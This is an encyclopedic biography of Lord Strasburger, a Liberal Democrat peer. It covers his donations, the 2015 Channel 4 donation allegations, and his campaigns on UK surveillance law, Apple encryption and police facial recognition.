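# Lord Strasburger: his career in business, the House of Lords and civil liberties

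## Business, party donations and the route to the House of Lords

Paul Strasburger, Baron Strasburger (born 1946), is a British businessman and Liberal Democrat politician who has sat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, since January 2011. He made his money by starting companies and gave a good deal of it to the Liberal Democrats, the centrist party that governed in coalition with the Conservatives from 2010 to 2015. He entered Parliament at 64 and, by his own account, had no experience of front-line politics. Since then he has worked mostly on state surveillance and police technology. He chairs Big Brother Watch, a British privacy and civil liberties campaign group, and in a 2026 speech he called for a moratorium on superintelligent AI. He has never been an MP or a minister, and any influence he has had began with his money.

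A life peer is a member of the Lords appointed for life, whose children do not inherit the title. Most peers take a party whip, meaning that they belong to that party's group in Parliament. A whip is also the party's instruction on how to vote, and a "three-line" whip is the strongest kind. A non-affiliated peer belongs neither to a party group nor to the organised independents called crossbenchers. Strasburger was non-affiliated for nearly eleven weeks in 2015. A joint committee has members from both Houses, and Parliament often sets one up to examine a draft bill before the government introduces it. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page lists three joint committees for Strasburger, two of them on draft surveillance laws.

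### The companies

Almost everything publicly known about how Strasburger made his money comes from Strasburger himself. In his maiden speech in June 2011, published by the party supporters' website Lib Dem Voice as *Lord Paul Strasburger's maiden speech*, he told the House that he had spent his career creating businesses from scratch, "mostly in the computing and security industries". He attributed his success, which he called small, to always aiming to delight his customers and to being "clear about where the exit door is before I go in". He said he had managed to retire "at the third attempt" six years earlier, in about 2005.

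He named no company in the speech and gave no dates or sale prices, and there is little else on the public record. The businesses publicly linked to him are mostly of a different kind. Peers must declare their financial interests, and in the register that UK Parliament published in November 2014 he declared that he was a director of and shareholder in Reside Bath Ltd, a residential letting agency. He also declared rental property in Bath, London and the French Alps, and seats on the boards of three small companies that leaseholders had formed to maintain their buildings. His other shareholdings included Wal-Mart, a diamond wholesaler, a ticketing firm, a data-centre company and a community energy society near Bath.

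None of these entries identifies the computing and security firms. The data-centre company, Aegis Data Holdings, is the closest in subject, but he declared it as a shareholding, and nothing in the entry indicates that he founded it. Companies House's *Paul Cline STRASBURGER* does not identify the firms either. It lists only one appointment, as secretary of a Bath property management company since October 2019, and must be incomplete, given the directorships he declared to the Lords. International Business Times (2015) called him the wealthy director of a letting agency in Bath. This was accurate, but it described his work after retiring rather than the career that had paid for it.

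By late 2021 he was declaring himself a person with significant control of the letting agency, a legal category that generally means holding more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes. His portfolio had also moved towards technology, with shares in Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Tesla, and in small firms making carbon-accounting software and renewably powered desalination plants. By then he was also a director of Big Brother Watch. He therefore held shares in technology companies during some of the years in which he criticised uses of technology. Peers had to register non-controlling shareholdings only if they were worth more than £50,000, and the entries do not give their exact size. Readers assessing his later views on surveillance technology have little evidence of his technical background beyond that one line in his maiden speech.

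### Donations and the peerage

Strasburger became involved with the Liberal Democrats in Bath in 2005, about the time he stopped work. Between 2006 and 2010 he donated £709,900.40 to the party and its politicians. The central party received £483,625, a little over two thirds of the total. The Bath constituency party received £170,719.29, nearly a quarter, which is a very large sum for one local party. The remaining £55,000 or so went in smaller amounts to three MPs and to the constituency parties in Wells, Eastleigh and North East Somerset. The MPs were Don Foster, who represented Bath, Menzies Campbell, who led the party for part of the period, and Chris Huhne.

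International Business Times reported a higher total in 2015, saying that Strasburger and his wife had together given almost £1 million since 2005. That total is compatible with the lower one because it includes her donations and covers about five more years.

His name was on a list of new peers published on Friday 19 November 2010. The list had 54 names from across the parties, according to Lib Dem Voice's *So, how did Michael Crick do?*, which checked a BBC journalist's predictions about it. He became Baron Strasburger, of Langridge in the County of Somerset, on 10 January 2011. He took his seat on 12 January, so *Lord Strasburger*, his profile on the parliamentary tracking site TheyWorkForYou, gives that as the date he entered the Lords.

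Strasburger's peerage followed his donations, and critics of the Lords have asked whether donors in every large party earned their seats by giving money. The sources contain no evidence of a bargain in his case. Strasburger told the House that the invitation had astonished him, and that when the telephone call came he wondered whether they had rung the wrong Strasburger. But he also said that he had no background in politics "at the sharp end", and his giving is the only well-documented part of his record with the party before 2010. The donations probably helped bring him to the leadership's notice.

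### Bail for Michael Brown

One of Strasburger's financial commitments in those years, standing surety for the businessman Michael Brown, went badly wrong. Brown was based in Majorca, and his company, 5th Avenue Partners, gave the Liberal Democrats £2.4 million in February and March 2005, the largest donation the party had ever received. Prosecutors later charged Brown with several offences. As surety, Strasburger promised the court a sum of money that he would lose if Brown failed to appear.

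Brown failed to appear, and on 29 July 2008 a judge at Southwark Crown Court issued a warrant for his arrest for breaching his bail, less than six weeks before he was due to stand trial on 18 charges (Press Association, *Arrest warrant issued for fraud trial donor*, The Independent, 2008). The trial went ahead without him. In November 2008 a jury convicted him of theft, providing false information and perverting the course of justice, and the judge sentenced him to seven years. Police in the Dominican Republic arrested him in January 2012, and another judge later added six months for the breach of bail (*Extra six months jail for Lib Dem donor Michael Brown*, The Independent).

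Strasburger forfeited the bail money. The Sunday Telegraph reported in 2011, in a story a blogger reposted on the page *Tony Blair's Byzantine world of advisers and lucrative deals* (2011), that "a Liberal Democrat peer" had "unwittingly" put up a surety of £250,000. The description fits Strasburger, who had joined the Lords that January, though a reposted newspaper story is not strong authority for the exact sum. "Unwittingly" implies that Brown's flight took him by surprise. The Electoral Commission, which regulates political finance in the UK, concluded in November 2009 that Brown's company had met the requirements for a permissible donor to the party and took no further action.

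### The maiden speech and an elected Lords

Strasburger, himself an appointed peer, gave his first speech in a debate on the coalition government's draft bill to replace most appointed peers with elected ones. He said that before he arrived he had firmly believed the Lords needed to be wholly elected to have any democratic legitimacy, but that five months of mostly listening had changed his mind. He now favoured a mostly elected chamber with "a significant minority of appointed Members".

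His reasons were practical. Bills arrived from the Commons in a state he charitably described as work in progress, and somebody had to scrutinise and improve them. He thought the existing members of the Lords did this well. They had outgrown "the raw ambition that afflicts us in our youth", they did not always vote along party lines, and some had skills from careers outside politics that an election would not necessarily bring in.

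This argument is respectable and common among people who have just joined the Lords. Strasburger was the kind of member it described, and he did not hide this. He still supported an elected majority, which would have removed most of his new colleagues from the House. The draft bill proposed that four-fifths of members be elected, so his position was close to his own government's. The coalition abandoned the reform in 2012.

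He also said in the speech that he and his wife supported the arts in Bath and helped disadvantaged children and young adults, some of whom he had seen break out of what he called a cycle of deprivation and criminality. He described the couple as "keen environmental activists" and said he had been on two Arctic expeditions, where he had seen the effects of climate change on the ice. He did not mention surveillance or civil liberties, on which he spent much of the following decade.

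### The Dispatches film of 2015

After joining the Lords he kept raising money for the party, and by 2014 he was a key member of its fundraising committee. That work led to the most serious allegation against him, made in an undercover film by *Dispatches*, a current affairs programme on Britain's Channel 4.

Under the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000, a party must report to the Electoral Commission the name of anyone who gives it more than £7,500 in a calendar year, and the Commission puts the name on a public register. A rich person's relatives may give their own money under their own names, but *Lord Strasburger resigns from Lib Dems over '£10,000 illegal donation' allegations* (Campbell, 2015) explained that the law does not permit the use of a proxy to hide the real donor. The case therefore depended on whose money a particular £10,000 was and what Strasburger understood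 about it.

The fullest account of the filming is Channel 4's own press release, *Deputy PM Nick Clegg suggested ways businessman could split donation*, which presents the case against those filmed. The programme's makers wanted to find out what access a rich donor could get to senior politicians. They recruited Paul Wilmott, a mathematician and former hedge fund manager, who joined the three largest parties and indicated that he might give up to £50,000 but did not want to be named.

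Over six months Strasburger invited Wilmott to several events. The first that Channel 4 described was a private lunch in Bath on 2 November 2014 with Vince Cable, the Business Secretary, at £1,000 a head. In the invitation, Strasburger politely reminded Wilmott to bring his cheque book. At a private meeting some weeks later, Wilmott raised what he called the privacy issue. Strasburger asked whether he had a business through which he could give. Wilmott replied that his businesses carried his own name, and Strasburger pointed out that Wilmott's wife could make the donation.

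On 27 November they met again at a reception in the Guildhall in Bath, where Strasburger introduced Wilmott to Nick Clegg, the party leader and Deputy Prime Minister. He told Clegg that they were "working out how to involve his family in making donations". Clegg said the limits applied to each calendar year, so a donor could give on either side of the new year. When Wilmott asked about donating in his wife's name, Strasburger said it was "perfectly legal", as long as she was genuinely his wife. Wilmott then suggested his stepfather, who had a different surname. Strasburger said yes, and asked whether the stepfather would normally have that sort of money to spend. Wilmott avoided the question by saying that he and his stepfather did not discuss money, and Strasburger did not press him.

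In January 2015, at an event to mark Don Foster's retirement, Wilmott handed over a cheque for £10,000 in the name of a man posing as his stepfather. He said the cheque came from his stepfather "because of this issue about the names" and that he had made sure the man had the money to cover it. Strasburger replied "Perfect" and "Wonderful". To make sure Strasburger understood, the programme-makers then had Wilmott email him to explain that the money he had transferred to his stepfather had not yet cleared, and to ask whether the party could wait until Monday to cash the cheque. Strasburger replied that it had been paid in on the Friday and that he hoped this was not a problem.

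The email is the most damaging item in Channel 4's account, because it states that the money was Wilmott's. The timing helps Strasburger a little, since he said that the party had banked the cheque on 30 January, before he answered the email, and had first confirmed from Wilmott's information that the stepfather was a permissible donor. (Channel 4 says the party cashed the cheque on 4 February, which may be when it cleared.) But a party has 30 days to return a donation before the law treats it as accepted, and the email arrived in time for someone to act on it.

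Channel 4 showed the footage to Sir Alistair Graham, a former chairman of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethics in public office. He thought Strasburger had "been involved in an unlawful process" and that there had been a real attempt to deceive people about the source of the money. He thought Clegg's remark about calendar years was surprising from a party leader but perhaps not a breach of the rules. Graham's opinion had no legal force.

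On Friday 20 March 2015, three days before the film was broadcast, Strasburger issued a statement accusing the programme-makers of "cynical and contrived entrapment-style journalism", a phrase quoted in ITV News' *Liberal Democrat peer resigns over donor allegations*. He said he was a retired businessman, not a career politician, and had raised funds as a volunteer with no personal benefit. He wrote, "I do not think I have committed any offence", but said he had invited the Electoral Commission to investigate him because everyone should be accountable. He stopped fundraising and gave up the party whip "until the investigation is completed", words that also appear in Lib Dem Voice's *Paul Strasburger stands down from Lib Dem Lords group pending investigation* (2015). Campbell reported that he had resigned from the party itself, but his statement referred only to the party's group in the Lords.

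The Liberal Democrats told Channel 4 that Clegg and Cable had behaved entirely correctly, and that the party's compliance staff had had no reason to think the money came from anyone but the person named on the cheque. The party had itself referred the matter to the Commission, and asked whether to hand over the £10,000 or return it. It also said it would now require donors whose gifts had to be declared to confirm that the money was a personal gift from their own funds. Such a check in January might have prevented this donation.

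A little over a month before the May 2015 general election, the Commission passed the case to the Metropolitan Police as a potential "criminal matter", along with a separate case about another of the party's fundraisers. HuffPost reported that both men denied doing anything illegal. A police spokesman said officers from the force's special inquiry team were assessing the two cases.

How that assessment ended is unclear. The press reports end while the police still had the case, and none mentions a charge or a finding against Strasburger. UK Parliament lists him as non-affiliated from 20 March to 2 June 2015, and then as a Liberal Democrat again. Neither Parliament's page nor TheyWorkForYou's gives a reason for the change. His return does not show that the police had cleared him, because his promise to stay out of the party until the investigation was over concerned the Electoral Commission's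 inquiry, and he made it before the police were involved. In November 2015 he joined the joint committee on the draft Investigatory Powers Bill.

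## Surveillance law and secret courts, 2012 to 2016

Strasburger came to civil liberties through committee work. In June 2012, seventeen months after he took his seat, the Home Office published a draft Communications Data Bill, and he joined the joint committee that examined it.

### The draft Communications Data Bill

Communications data records who contacted whom, when, where and how, but not the content of the message. The police had long obtained it from telephone companies, which keep it for billing. Internet companies have no business reason to keep most of the equivalent records, and the draft bill would have let the Home Secretary order them to do so. Two kinds of data caused particular trouble, Strasburger recalled in a 2015 speech included in Parallel Parliament's *36 Lord Strasburger debates involving the Home Office* (2020), a page of extracts from the official record. "Web logs"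 would have listed every website a customer visited, up to the first slash in the address, and "third-party data" would have covered customers' use of outside services such as Facebook and Twitter. The bill also provided for a "request filter" that would have let public bodies search all the companies' stored data at once.

The committee had twelve members. Its chairman, Lord Blencathra, was a former Conservative Home Office minister, and Lord Armstrong of Ilminster had been Margaret Thatcher's Cabinet Secretary. Strasburger later said it was "hardly a hotbed of lefty liberals", in a speech reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Counter-Terrorism and Security Bill* (2015). The committee met 20 times over five months and heard 54 witnesses.

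In December 2012 the committee accepted a case for giving law enforcement some further access to communications data, but opposed the bill as drafted. It found the draft "too sweeping" and said it "goes further than it need or should" (Out-Law, 2012). According to Open Rights Group's *Briefing on the Joint Committee's final report* (2012), the committee called Home Office figures "fanciful and misleading" and expected the cost to exceed the predicted £1.8 billion "by a considerable margin". Members could not agree whether the authorities should have web logs at all.

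The Prime Minister promised to rewrite the bill. Armstrong said that he and Blencathra had seen a new version that took full account of their criticisms, but the Liberal Democrats would not agree to it and it never reached Parliament.

### Secret courts

The government was meanwhile taking the Justice and Security Bill through the Lords. The bill extended "closed material procedures" to civil cases involving national security. Patrick (2012) explained in *Secret Courts remixed* that one side and its legal team have to leave the court during such a procedure, and a security-cleared special advocate represents that side instead. Opponents called these hearings secret courts.

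Strasburger attacked the idea of closed hearings in June 2012. He said claimants could not challenge evidence they had never seen, and that this evidence might be mistaken or even "complete fiction". Judges could already protect secrets through public interest immunity, under which a minister signs a certificate and the judge decides whether to withhold, edit or release the material. Strasburger thought this worked well. He quoted a memorandum signed by 50 special advocates, the lawyers who knew closed hearings best, that called the hearings "inherently unfair".

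Ministers had a stronger argument for the bill than Strasburger acknowledged. When a judge withholds material under public interest immunity, neither side can rely on it, so an agency with a good defence based on secret material may have to settle the claim. Strasburger mentioned this argument only to say that nobody had produced evidence for it. He believed the bill's real purpose was to spare the agencies embarrassment, after a recent case had, in his words, exposed their involvement in rendition and torture.

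Peers defeated the government three times on the bill in November 2012, and the Commons then removed their changes. On 26 March 2013 the Lords voted on whether to restore one of these changes, which would have allowed closed hearings only as a last resort. The Liberal Democrat leadership imposed a three-line whip against it. Strasburger and 25 other Liberal Democrat peers defied the whip, but the amendment was defeated by 16 votes.

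In *Reflections on the battle against Secret Courts*, Strasburger blamed Labour peers for staying away. He also claimed that Conservative whips had shown a James Bond film to keep their own peers in the building. A reader pointed out under the article that 29 Liberal Democrats had voted with the government. If nine of them had switched sides, the amendment would have passed. Tony Greaves, a Liberal Democrat peer, replied that about a dozen of the 29 held government posts, which left the rebels ahead by 26 to 17 among those free to choose.

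The party's conference had called for this part of the bill to be withdrawn, and some members resigned when their leaders went ahead with it. Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat justice minister, defended the leadership. In *Justice and Security Bill*, he asked what the bill would have looked like if either larger party had governed alone, and said that the Liberal Democrats had forced "essential safeguards" into it. Strasburger accused the leadership of being asleep at the wheel but stayed in the party. The bill became law that spring.

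### Snowden, and watching everybody

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. Some described Tempora, a programme in which GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, copied traffic, including its content, from internet cables. Such bulk collection gathers the data of large numbers of people, most of whom are not suspected of anything.

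That November, Strasburger told the Lords that Snowden and the Guardian had been "brave and highly responsible". The peer who opened the same debate called the leak "grossly irresponsible", though he thought a jury would probably acquit Snowden on public interest grounds (Parallel Parliament, 2013). Strasburger blamed the ministers and committees who should have been watching GCHQ, not the agency itself, which he expected to grab every tool it could.

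Strasburger was angriest about 2012, when Home Office officials repeatedly told his committee that there was a 25% gap in the communications data the authorities could collect, but did not mention Tempora even in private sessions. He called this a "deliberate deception of Parliament" and said the officials should consider their positions. They had certainly left the committee without information it needed. He also concluded that there had never been a gap, but that does not follow, because the 2012 bill was largely for the police, who could not simply use whatever GCHQ collected, and British courts do not generally admit intercepted material as evidence.

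He set out his principle most fully for the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), the group of parliamentarians that oversees the intelligence agencies. In *Submission to ISC Inquiry* (Strasburger, 2015), he accepted that the state must be able to intrude deeply on people it reasonably suspects of the most serious crimes, but said it should not extend that power to the whole population, "turning us all into suspects". He argued that Parliament had never agreed to this and that a less benevolent government might one day misuse the collected data. He also doubted that mass surveillance worked. Officials often said that finding a needle requires a haystack, and he replied that adding hay does not help. American officials had credited mass surveillance with disrupting 54 plots, but almost all the cases turned out to have come to light through ordinary surveillance of particular phones and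 email addresses.

His figure of 550,000 requests a year for communications data supports his case less well. Most of the requests had nothing to do with terrorism, which is a fair point against ministers who justify all surveillance by national security. But a police request for a particular person's records is targeted surveillance, which he supported in principle.

The submission stated bluntly that the ISC was widely seen as an "apologist or spokesperson" for the agencies, and that only a Royal Commission would command public confidence. A note at the end says he spent 20 years in the IT industry, which adds to the limited record of his business career, but it misdates both his arrival in the Lords and the 2012 committee by a year.

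Sir David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, argued instead to the same inquiry that security allows a state to protect other rights, including privacy, so more of one need not mean less of the other (Omand, 2015, *Evidence for the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament*). Ministers added that bulk data sits unexamined until someone comes to the authorities' attention. In its March 2015 report, the ISC found that GCHQ's systems operated on only a very small percentage of the links that make up the internet. That counts against Strasburger's claim, made two months earlier, that Tempora took in "100% of internet traffic". It does not settle the underlying disagreement over whether the state intrudes on people when it stores their data or only when an official looks at it. The ISC did agree with Strasburger that the law needed replacing.

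He was more flexible in practice than the submission suggests. In July 2014, after the European Court of Justice had struck down the directive behind Britain's data-retention rules, the government rushed an emergency replacement through Parliament in about a week. Strasburger called the timetable a "scandalous affront to democracy" and acknowledged that companies would store data about vast numbers of innocent people, but he supported the bill because he feared the police would otherwise be left with nothing. He also liked the concessions Nick Clegg had won, including an expiry date at the end of 2016 and a review of the law by David Anderson QC, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation.

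### The amendments of January 2015

In January 2015, soon after the terrorist attacks in Paris, Lord King of Bridgwater and other peers tried to add much of the 2012 draft to the Counter-Terrorism and Security Bill. Armstrong supported them. He said the threat had grown and that waiting for the next Parliament could delay new powers until well into 2016. The amendments would have given only the police and the intelligence agencies access to the data, and would have expired early in the new Parliament. Companies would have held the data, and officials would have had to justify each request for it.

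Strasburger answered that the 2012 committee had made about 100 criticisms of the draft and that the amendments dealt with one, so they were "infested with the remaining 99 flaws". He added that the agencies had already known of the attackers in Paris, and of those who murdered a soldier in Woolwich in 2013, so more data would not obviously have helped.

Armstrong and Strasburger had sat on the same committee and agreed the same report. Armstrong admitted that the text of the amendments was defective, but explained that their sponsors had been forced to copy the old draft because the Home Office had never published the new one. He was right about the delay. He expected the sponsors to withdraw the amendments if ministers brought forward the revised version. The 99 flaws Strasburger cited were therefore a good reason to reject the wording, but a weaker reason to reject the proposal itself.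 The amendments did not become law.

### The Wilson doctrine

In 1966 the Prime Minister, Harold Wilson, told MPs that their telephones would not be tapped, a policy known as the Wilson doctrine. Strasburger received a written answer about the doctrine in July 2013. He raised it again on 22 July 2015, a few weeks after regaining the party whip, when he asked how GCHQ managed to leave out parliamentarians if it was collecting everyone's data indiscriminately. The exchange appears in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord Strasburger and Baroness Chisholm of Owlpen* (2015).

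The minister, Baroness Chisholm, would not comment because the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, was due to consider the doctrine the next day. Two Green parliamentarians and the former MP George Galloway had brought the case. In October the tribunal ruled that the doctrine had "no legal effect" and did not apply to mass collection (May, 2015, *Intelligence agencies can monitor MPs, tribunal rules*). GCHQ therefore did not have to leave out parliamentarians' communications, which answered Strasburger's question.

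### The draft Investigatory Powers Bill

Anderson reported in June 2015 that judges should authorise warrants and that, if they did, bulk collection could continue. He found that nobody had made an operational case for third-party data, though officials had told the 2012 committee it was essential. Strasburger was delighted and predicted that neither House would pass a bill that did not include Anderson's plan for judicial warrants in full.

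Theresa May, the Home Secretary, published the draft Investigatory Powers Bill on 4 November 2015. It revived the proposal on web logs, now called "internet connection records", which companies would have to keep for up to 12 months. The draft also gave an explicit legal basis to bulk powers that the agencies were already using, including bulk interception, bulk hacking and the holding of "bulk personal datasets", large databases mostly about people of no intelligence interest. Its main new safeguard was a "double lock", under which a senior judge acting as a judicial commissioner would have to approve a warrant signed by a minister.

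The joint committee on the draft had 14 members, six of them Conservative and four Labour. Strasburger was the only Liberal Democrat and the only member who had sat on the 2012 committee. The committee had just ten weeks because the emergency law of 2014 was about to expire. In that time it heard 59 witnesses and received 148 written submissions. Strasburger complained that the earlier committee had had twice as long for a much smaller bill.

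The Joint Committee on the Draft Investigatory Powers Bill (2016) broadly supported the bill's powers and made 86 recommendations. It found a case "on balance" for internet connection records and proposed letting the police use them for more purposes, but it rejected the comparison with an itemised telephone bill and asked for clearer definitions. It asked for a fuller justification of bulk powers and admitted that secrecy prevented it from judging their value thoroughly. It still reasoned that the agencies were unlikely to ask for powers they thought useless. This is a poor argument, because an agency can sincerely believe in a power that does little good.

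None of those conclusions went to a vote. The minutes at the end of the report show that members agreed the paragraphs on internet connection records, and those accepting the safeguards on bulk powers, without a division. Strasburger later told the Lords that they should have nothing to do with internet connection records, but he did not divide the committee on them. The nine divisions were on other matters:

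| Question | Proposed by | For–against | Strasburger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult on other ways to exclude people in the UK from bulk interception and hacking | Stuart McDonald (SNP) | 4–10 | For; lost |
| Let judges decide warrants on their merits | McDonald | 4–10 | For; lost |
| Spell out that judges must weigh necessity, proportionality and the merits | Strasburger | 6–7 | For; lost |
| Soften the call to abolish emergency procedures for communications data | Victoria Atkins (Conservative) | 5–9 | Against; won |
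| Keep the call for a specific authorisation for each bulk personal dataset | Vote on the existing text | 7–7 | For; text stayed |
| Require judges' approval for national security and technical capability notices | McDonald | 2–12 | For; lost |
| Protect parliamentarians' communications more widely | McDonald | 6–8 | For; lost |
| Let the Prime Minister appoint the commissioners after consulting the Lord Chief Justice | Baroness Browning (Conservative) | 5–9 | Against; won |
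| Remove the Home Secretary's power to change the commissioners' functions | McDonald | 5–9 | For; lost |

In *Report shows that nobody thinks Home Office is right on investigatory powers*, Strasburger told party supporters that he had "forced votes" on a range of issues and that "sometimes I got others on side and we won". The minutes list him on one amendment, which he lost, while McDonald proposed five. The minutes do not record who insisted on each vote, so Strasburger may have forced some of them, but of the three votes he won, two defeated Conservative amendments and the third was a tie. He was more accurate in the Lords that July, when he said of the votes that he had been "on the wrong end of most of them".

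His own amendment addressed a weakness in the double lock. Under the draft bill, judicial commissioners had to apply the principles of judicial review, under which a judge normally asks whether a decision was lawful and reasonable rather than whether it was right. McDonald wanted to delete that requirement. Strasburger proposed keeping it and adding that commissioners must consider the merits on the same written evidence as the minister. The Labour chairman, a bishop and a Conservative supported this compromise, which failed by one vote. The minutes do not list McDonald on either side. His support would probably not have saved the amendment, because it would only have tied the vote, and a tie on another paragraph left the draft report unchanged.

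The majority accepted May's argument that judicial review principles would give commissioners some flexibility. Strasburger could not see how a constraint would make them more flexible. He also pointed out that two sides normally argue before the judge in a judicial review, while the target of a warrant does not know the warrant exists. He told the Lords that this made the double lock a "1.5, or 1.4 lock".

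### The 2016 Act

Strasburger continued his campaign in the Lords from July to November 2016. His speeches, collected in Parallel Parliament's *11 Lord Strasburger debates involving the Ministry of Defence* (2016), concentrated on internet connection records, which he renamed "private activity records". He said that no other Western democracy collected them. According to him, Denmark had tried and given up because they were of almost no use to the police, and a second Danish scheme had failed because of its cost. He also thought that thieves would inevitably obtain the records, and cited the theft of data on 156,000 customers of the telecoms company TalkTalk.

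TalkTalk's chief executive, Baroness Harding, still defended the records. She said that people could also evade telephone tracking, and nobody thought that was a reason to abandon it. Lord Harris of Haringey, a Labour peer, said that plenty of terrorists and criminals make mistakes. The joint committee had already concluded that the Home Office had learned from the first Danish scheme. These replies deal reasonably well with the charge that the records would be useless. They do less to answer Lord Strasburger's worry about data theft, which the committee itself had called "an ongoing challenge".

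Some of the strongest opposition came from his own benches. Lord Carlile, a Liberal Democrat and a barrister, said he had appeared in two murder cases in which such investigative methods had led to a conviction, and that if the bill had created a monster it was "a monster of regulation". But the same day, Strasburger told the House that the Investigatory Powers Tribunal had just found that the agencies had unlawfully acquired communications data in bulk for a decade. The ruling was his best evidence for distrusting loosely drafted powers, because the agencies had relied on a vague section of a 1984 telecommunications law, without Parliament's knowledge.

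Anderson had by then completed a second review, which covered only bulk powers. In August 2016 he found a proven operational case for three of the four powers, and a distinct but not yet proven case for the fourth, bulk hacking. He left Parliament to decide whether the powers were proportionate. Menzies Campbell, a former party leader to whom Strasburger had once donated and now a fellow peer, thought they were. Strasburger asked which bodies outside the intelligence agencies held bulk personal datasets. The minister, Earl Howe, replied that "many of us have a telephone directory" and offered to write to Strasburger with any further information he could give.

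The Investigatory Powers Act became law in November 2016 and included internet connection records, the request filter and all the bulk powers. Strasburger lost on the main question, whether the state should collect data about everybody. He also failed to get a full commission to oversee the agencies, though Anderson and the joint committee had both wanted one. Howe objected to the expense, which Strasburger put at an estimated £500,000 a year.

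The Act's safeguards bear little relation to the votes in committee. Judicial commissioners now have to approve national security and technical capability notices, a proposal that Strasburger and McDonald had lost by 12 to 2. But the government kept broad "class" warrants for bulk personal datasets and an exception for emergencies, against two recommendations that Strasburger had helped to save. The Act also kept judicial review principles and added a duty on commissioners to take enough care to meet its privacy obligations. The Prime Minister appoints the commissioners, but only on a recommendation from senior figures including the Lord Chief Justice. The Home Secretary can still change their functions, though not their power to approve warrants. The Prime Minister must approve a warrant to intercept a parliamentarian's communications, but not a bulk warrant that may collect them.

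In July 2016 Strasburger moved an amendment requiring a judicial commissioner to approve access to internet connection records, citing an opinion that an adviser to the European Court of Justice had issued that morning. He withdrew the amendment after the debate. In December the court ruled that access to retained data generally needs prior approval by a court or an independent body. In 2018 the government changed the Act so that an independent office would decide most police requests for such data.

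## Police technology, encryption and protest

Strasburger lost the argument over bulk collection in 2016, and his later work on surveillance has mostly been about the police. He has done much of it as a campaigner as well as a peer. He had joined the board of Big Brother Watch by late 2021, and by autumn 2025 he was declaring in the Lords that he chaired it.

### Chairing a campaign group

Big Brother Watch uses public records and freedom of information requests to find out how the state watches people, and it lobbies, litigates and campaigns against what it finds. Live facial recognition is one of its main targets. The group's director, Silkie Carlo, used to work for Edward Snowden's legal defence fund. According to Big Brother Watch's *Our team*, the board also includes Sir David Davis, the Conservative MP who gave up his seat in 2008 to force a by-election over detention without charge.

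A peer is useful to such a group because the Lords gives individual members a lot of freedom. Any of them can propose an amendment to a bill and get a minister to answer it, whereas in the Commons the Speaker or a committee chair decides which amendments MPs debate. Peers usually withdraw their amendments at Committee stage after hearing the minister, and bring the better ones back at Report stage, where they are more likely to force a vote. They can also question ministers in the chamber or in writing. But the Commons can reverse anything the Lords votes for.

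Peers may chair campaign groups, but they must declare any relevant interest when they speak in the House. Strasburger declared his, as chair of Big Brother Watch, in his first speech on the Crime and Policing Bill and again in Committee (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*). In February 2026 the group's *Crime and Policing Bill Report Stage Briefing* urged peers to support "Lord Strasburger's amendment", and another peer quoted the group in the chamber the following month. Without the declaration, someone unaware of the connection might have taken the briefing and his speech for two independent opinions.

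According to TheyWorkForYou, he sat on three more committees. From June 2014 to August 2016 he was on the Lords Information Committee, which dealt with the House's library, website and information services. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, where he served from January 2021 to January 2024, was closer to his interests. During that time it published reports on how climate change threatens essential infrastructure (2022) and on ransomware (2023), and in the second it warned that Britain was badly prepared for a major attack. He also spent a year on the Science and Technology Committee, to January 2025, during which its reports covered subjects including long-duration energy storage and engineering biology. Parliament's record of his career lists no post as a party spokesperson. On the Crime and Policing Bill, Baroness Doocey and Lord Marks of Henley-on-Thames moved the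 main Liberal Democrat amendments on protest and police data, and Strasburger supported them from the back benches.

### Apple and encryption

In March 2025 Strasburger questioned the government about Apple's withdrawal of Advanced Data Protection from the UK. This optional setting encrypts most of what a customer stores in Apple's cloud, including photographs and phone backups, with keys that only the customer's own devices hold. Without it, Apple holds the keys to much of that material and can hand it over when it receives a warrant.

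The dispute arose from the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, under which the Home Secretary can serve a company with a technical capability notice. A notice can require the company to maintain a way of removing encryption it has applied, and the company must not reveal that it has received one. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Office had served such a notice on Apple and that it covered customers worldwide. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users, and repeated that it had never built a back door into its products and never would. Ministers have a policy of neither confirming nor denying that a notice exists, which limited what peers could learn by asking.

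The government argues that a warrant is worthless if only the suspect can unlock the data. Apple and most security engineers reply that a company cannot build a way in that only the police can use, and that criminals and foreign states would look for it too. Strasburger had always accepted intrusion on particular suspects and opposed it for everybody else. A notice like this one does not fit neatly into either category, because officers would still need a warrant to read a given person's files, but every customer's protection would be weaker.

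The Act requires a judicial commissioner to approve these notices, as Strasburger had wanted. If the reports were right, a commissioner had therefore approved this one. Apple challenged it at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which ruled in April 2025 that the Home Office could not keep the existence of the case secret. In August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the press reported a second notice, limited to British users' data.

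### Live facial recognition

The Crime and Policing Bill reached the Lords in 2025 and became the Crime and Policing Act on 29 April 2026. In his first speech on it, Strasburger said that several Acts and a statutory regulator control how the police take, keep and destroy DNA, but that nothing comparable exists for facial recognition, which he called "an astonishing omission". He thought facial recognition was far more intrusive, and said it was as if people were walking around with barcodes on their foreheads.

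Live facial recognition turns each passing face into a set of measurements and scores its similarity to the faces on a watchlist. If the score is above a threshold, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more people on the watchlist. Lord Hanson of Flint, the Home Office minister, told the House that the system deletes a face immediately if it finds no match.

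Strasburger exaggerated when he said that there was no protection or oversight. Human rights and data protection law both apply to facial recognition, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled under them that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. He was right that Parliament had never passed an Act specifically to govern the technology. The comparison with DNA is only partly fair. A camera can identify people at a distance without their knowledge, but a DNA sample reveals far more about them and their relatives.

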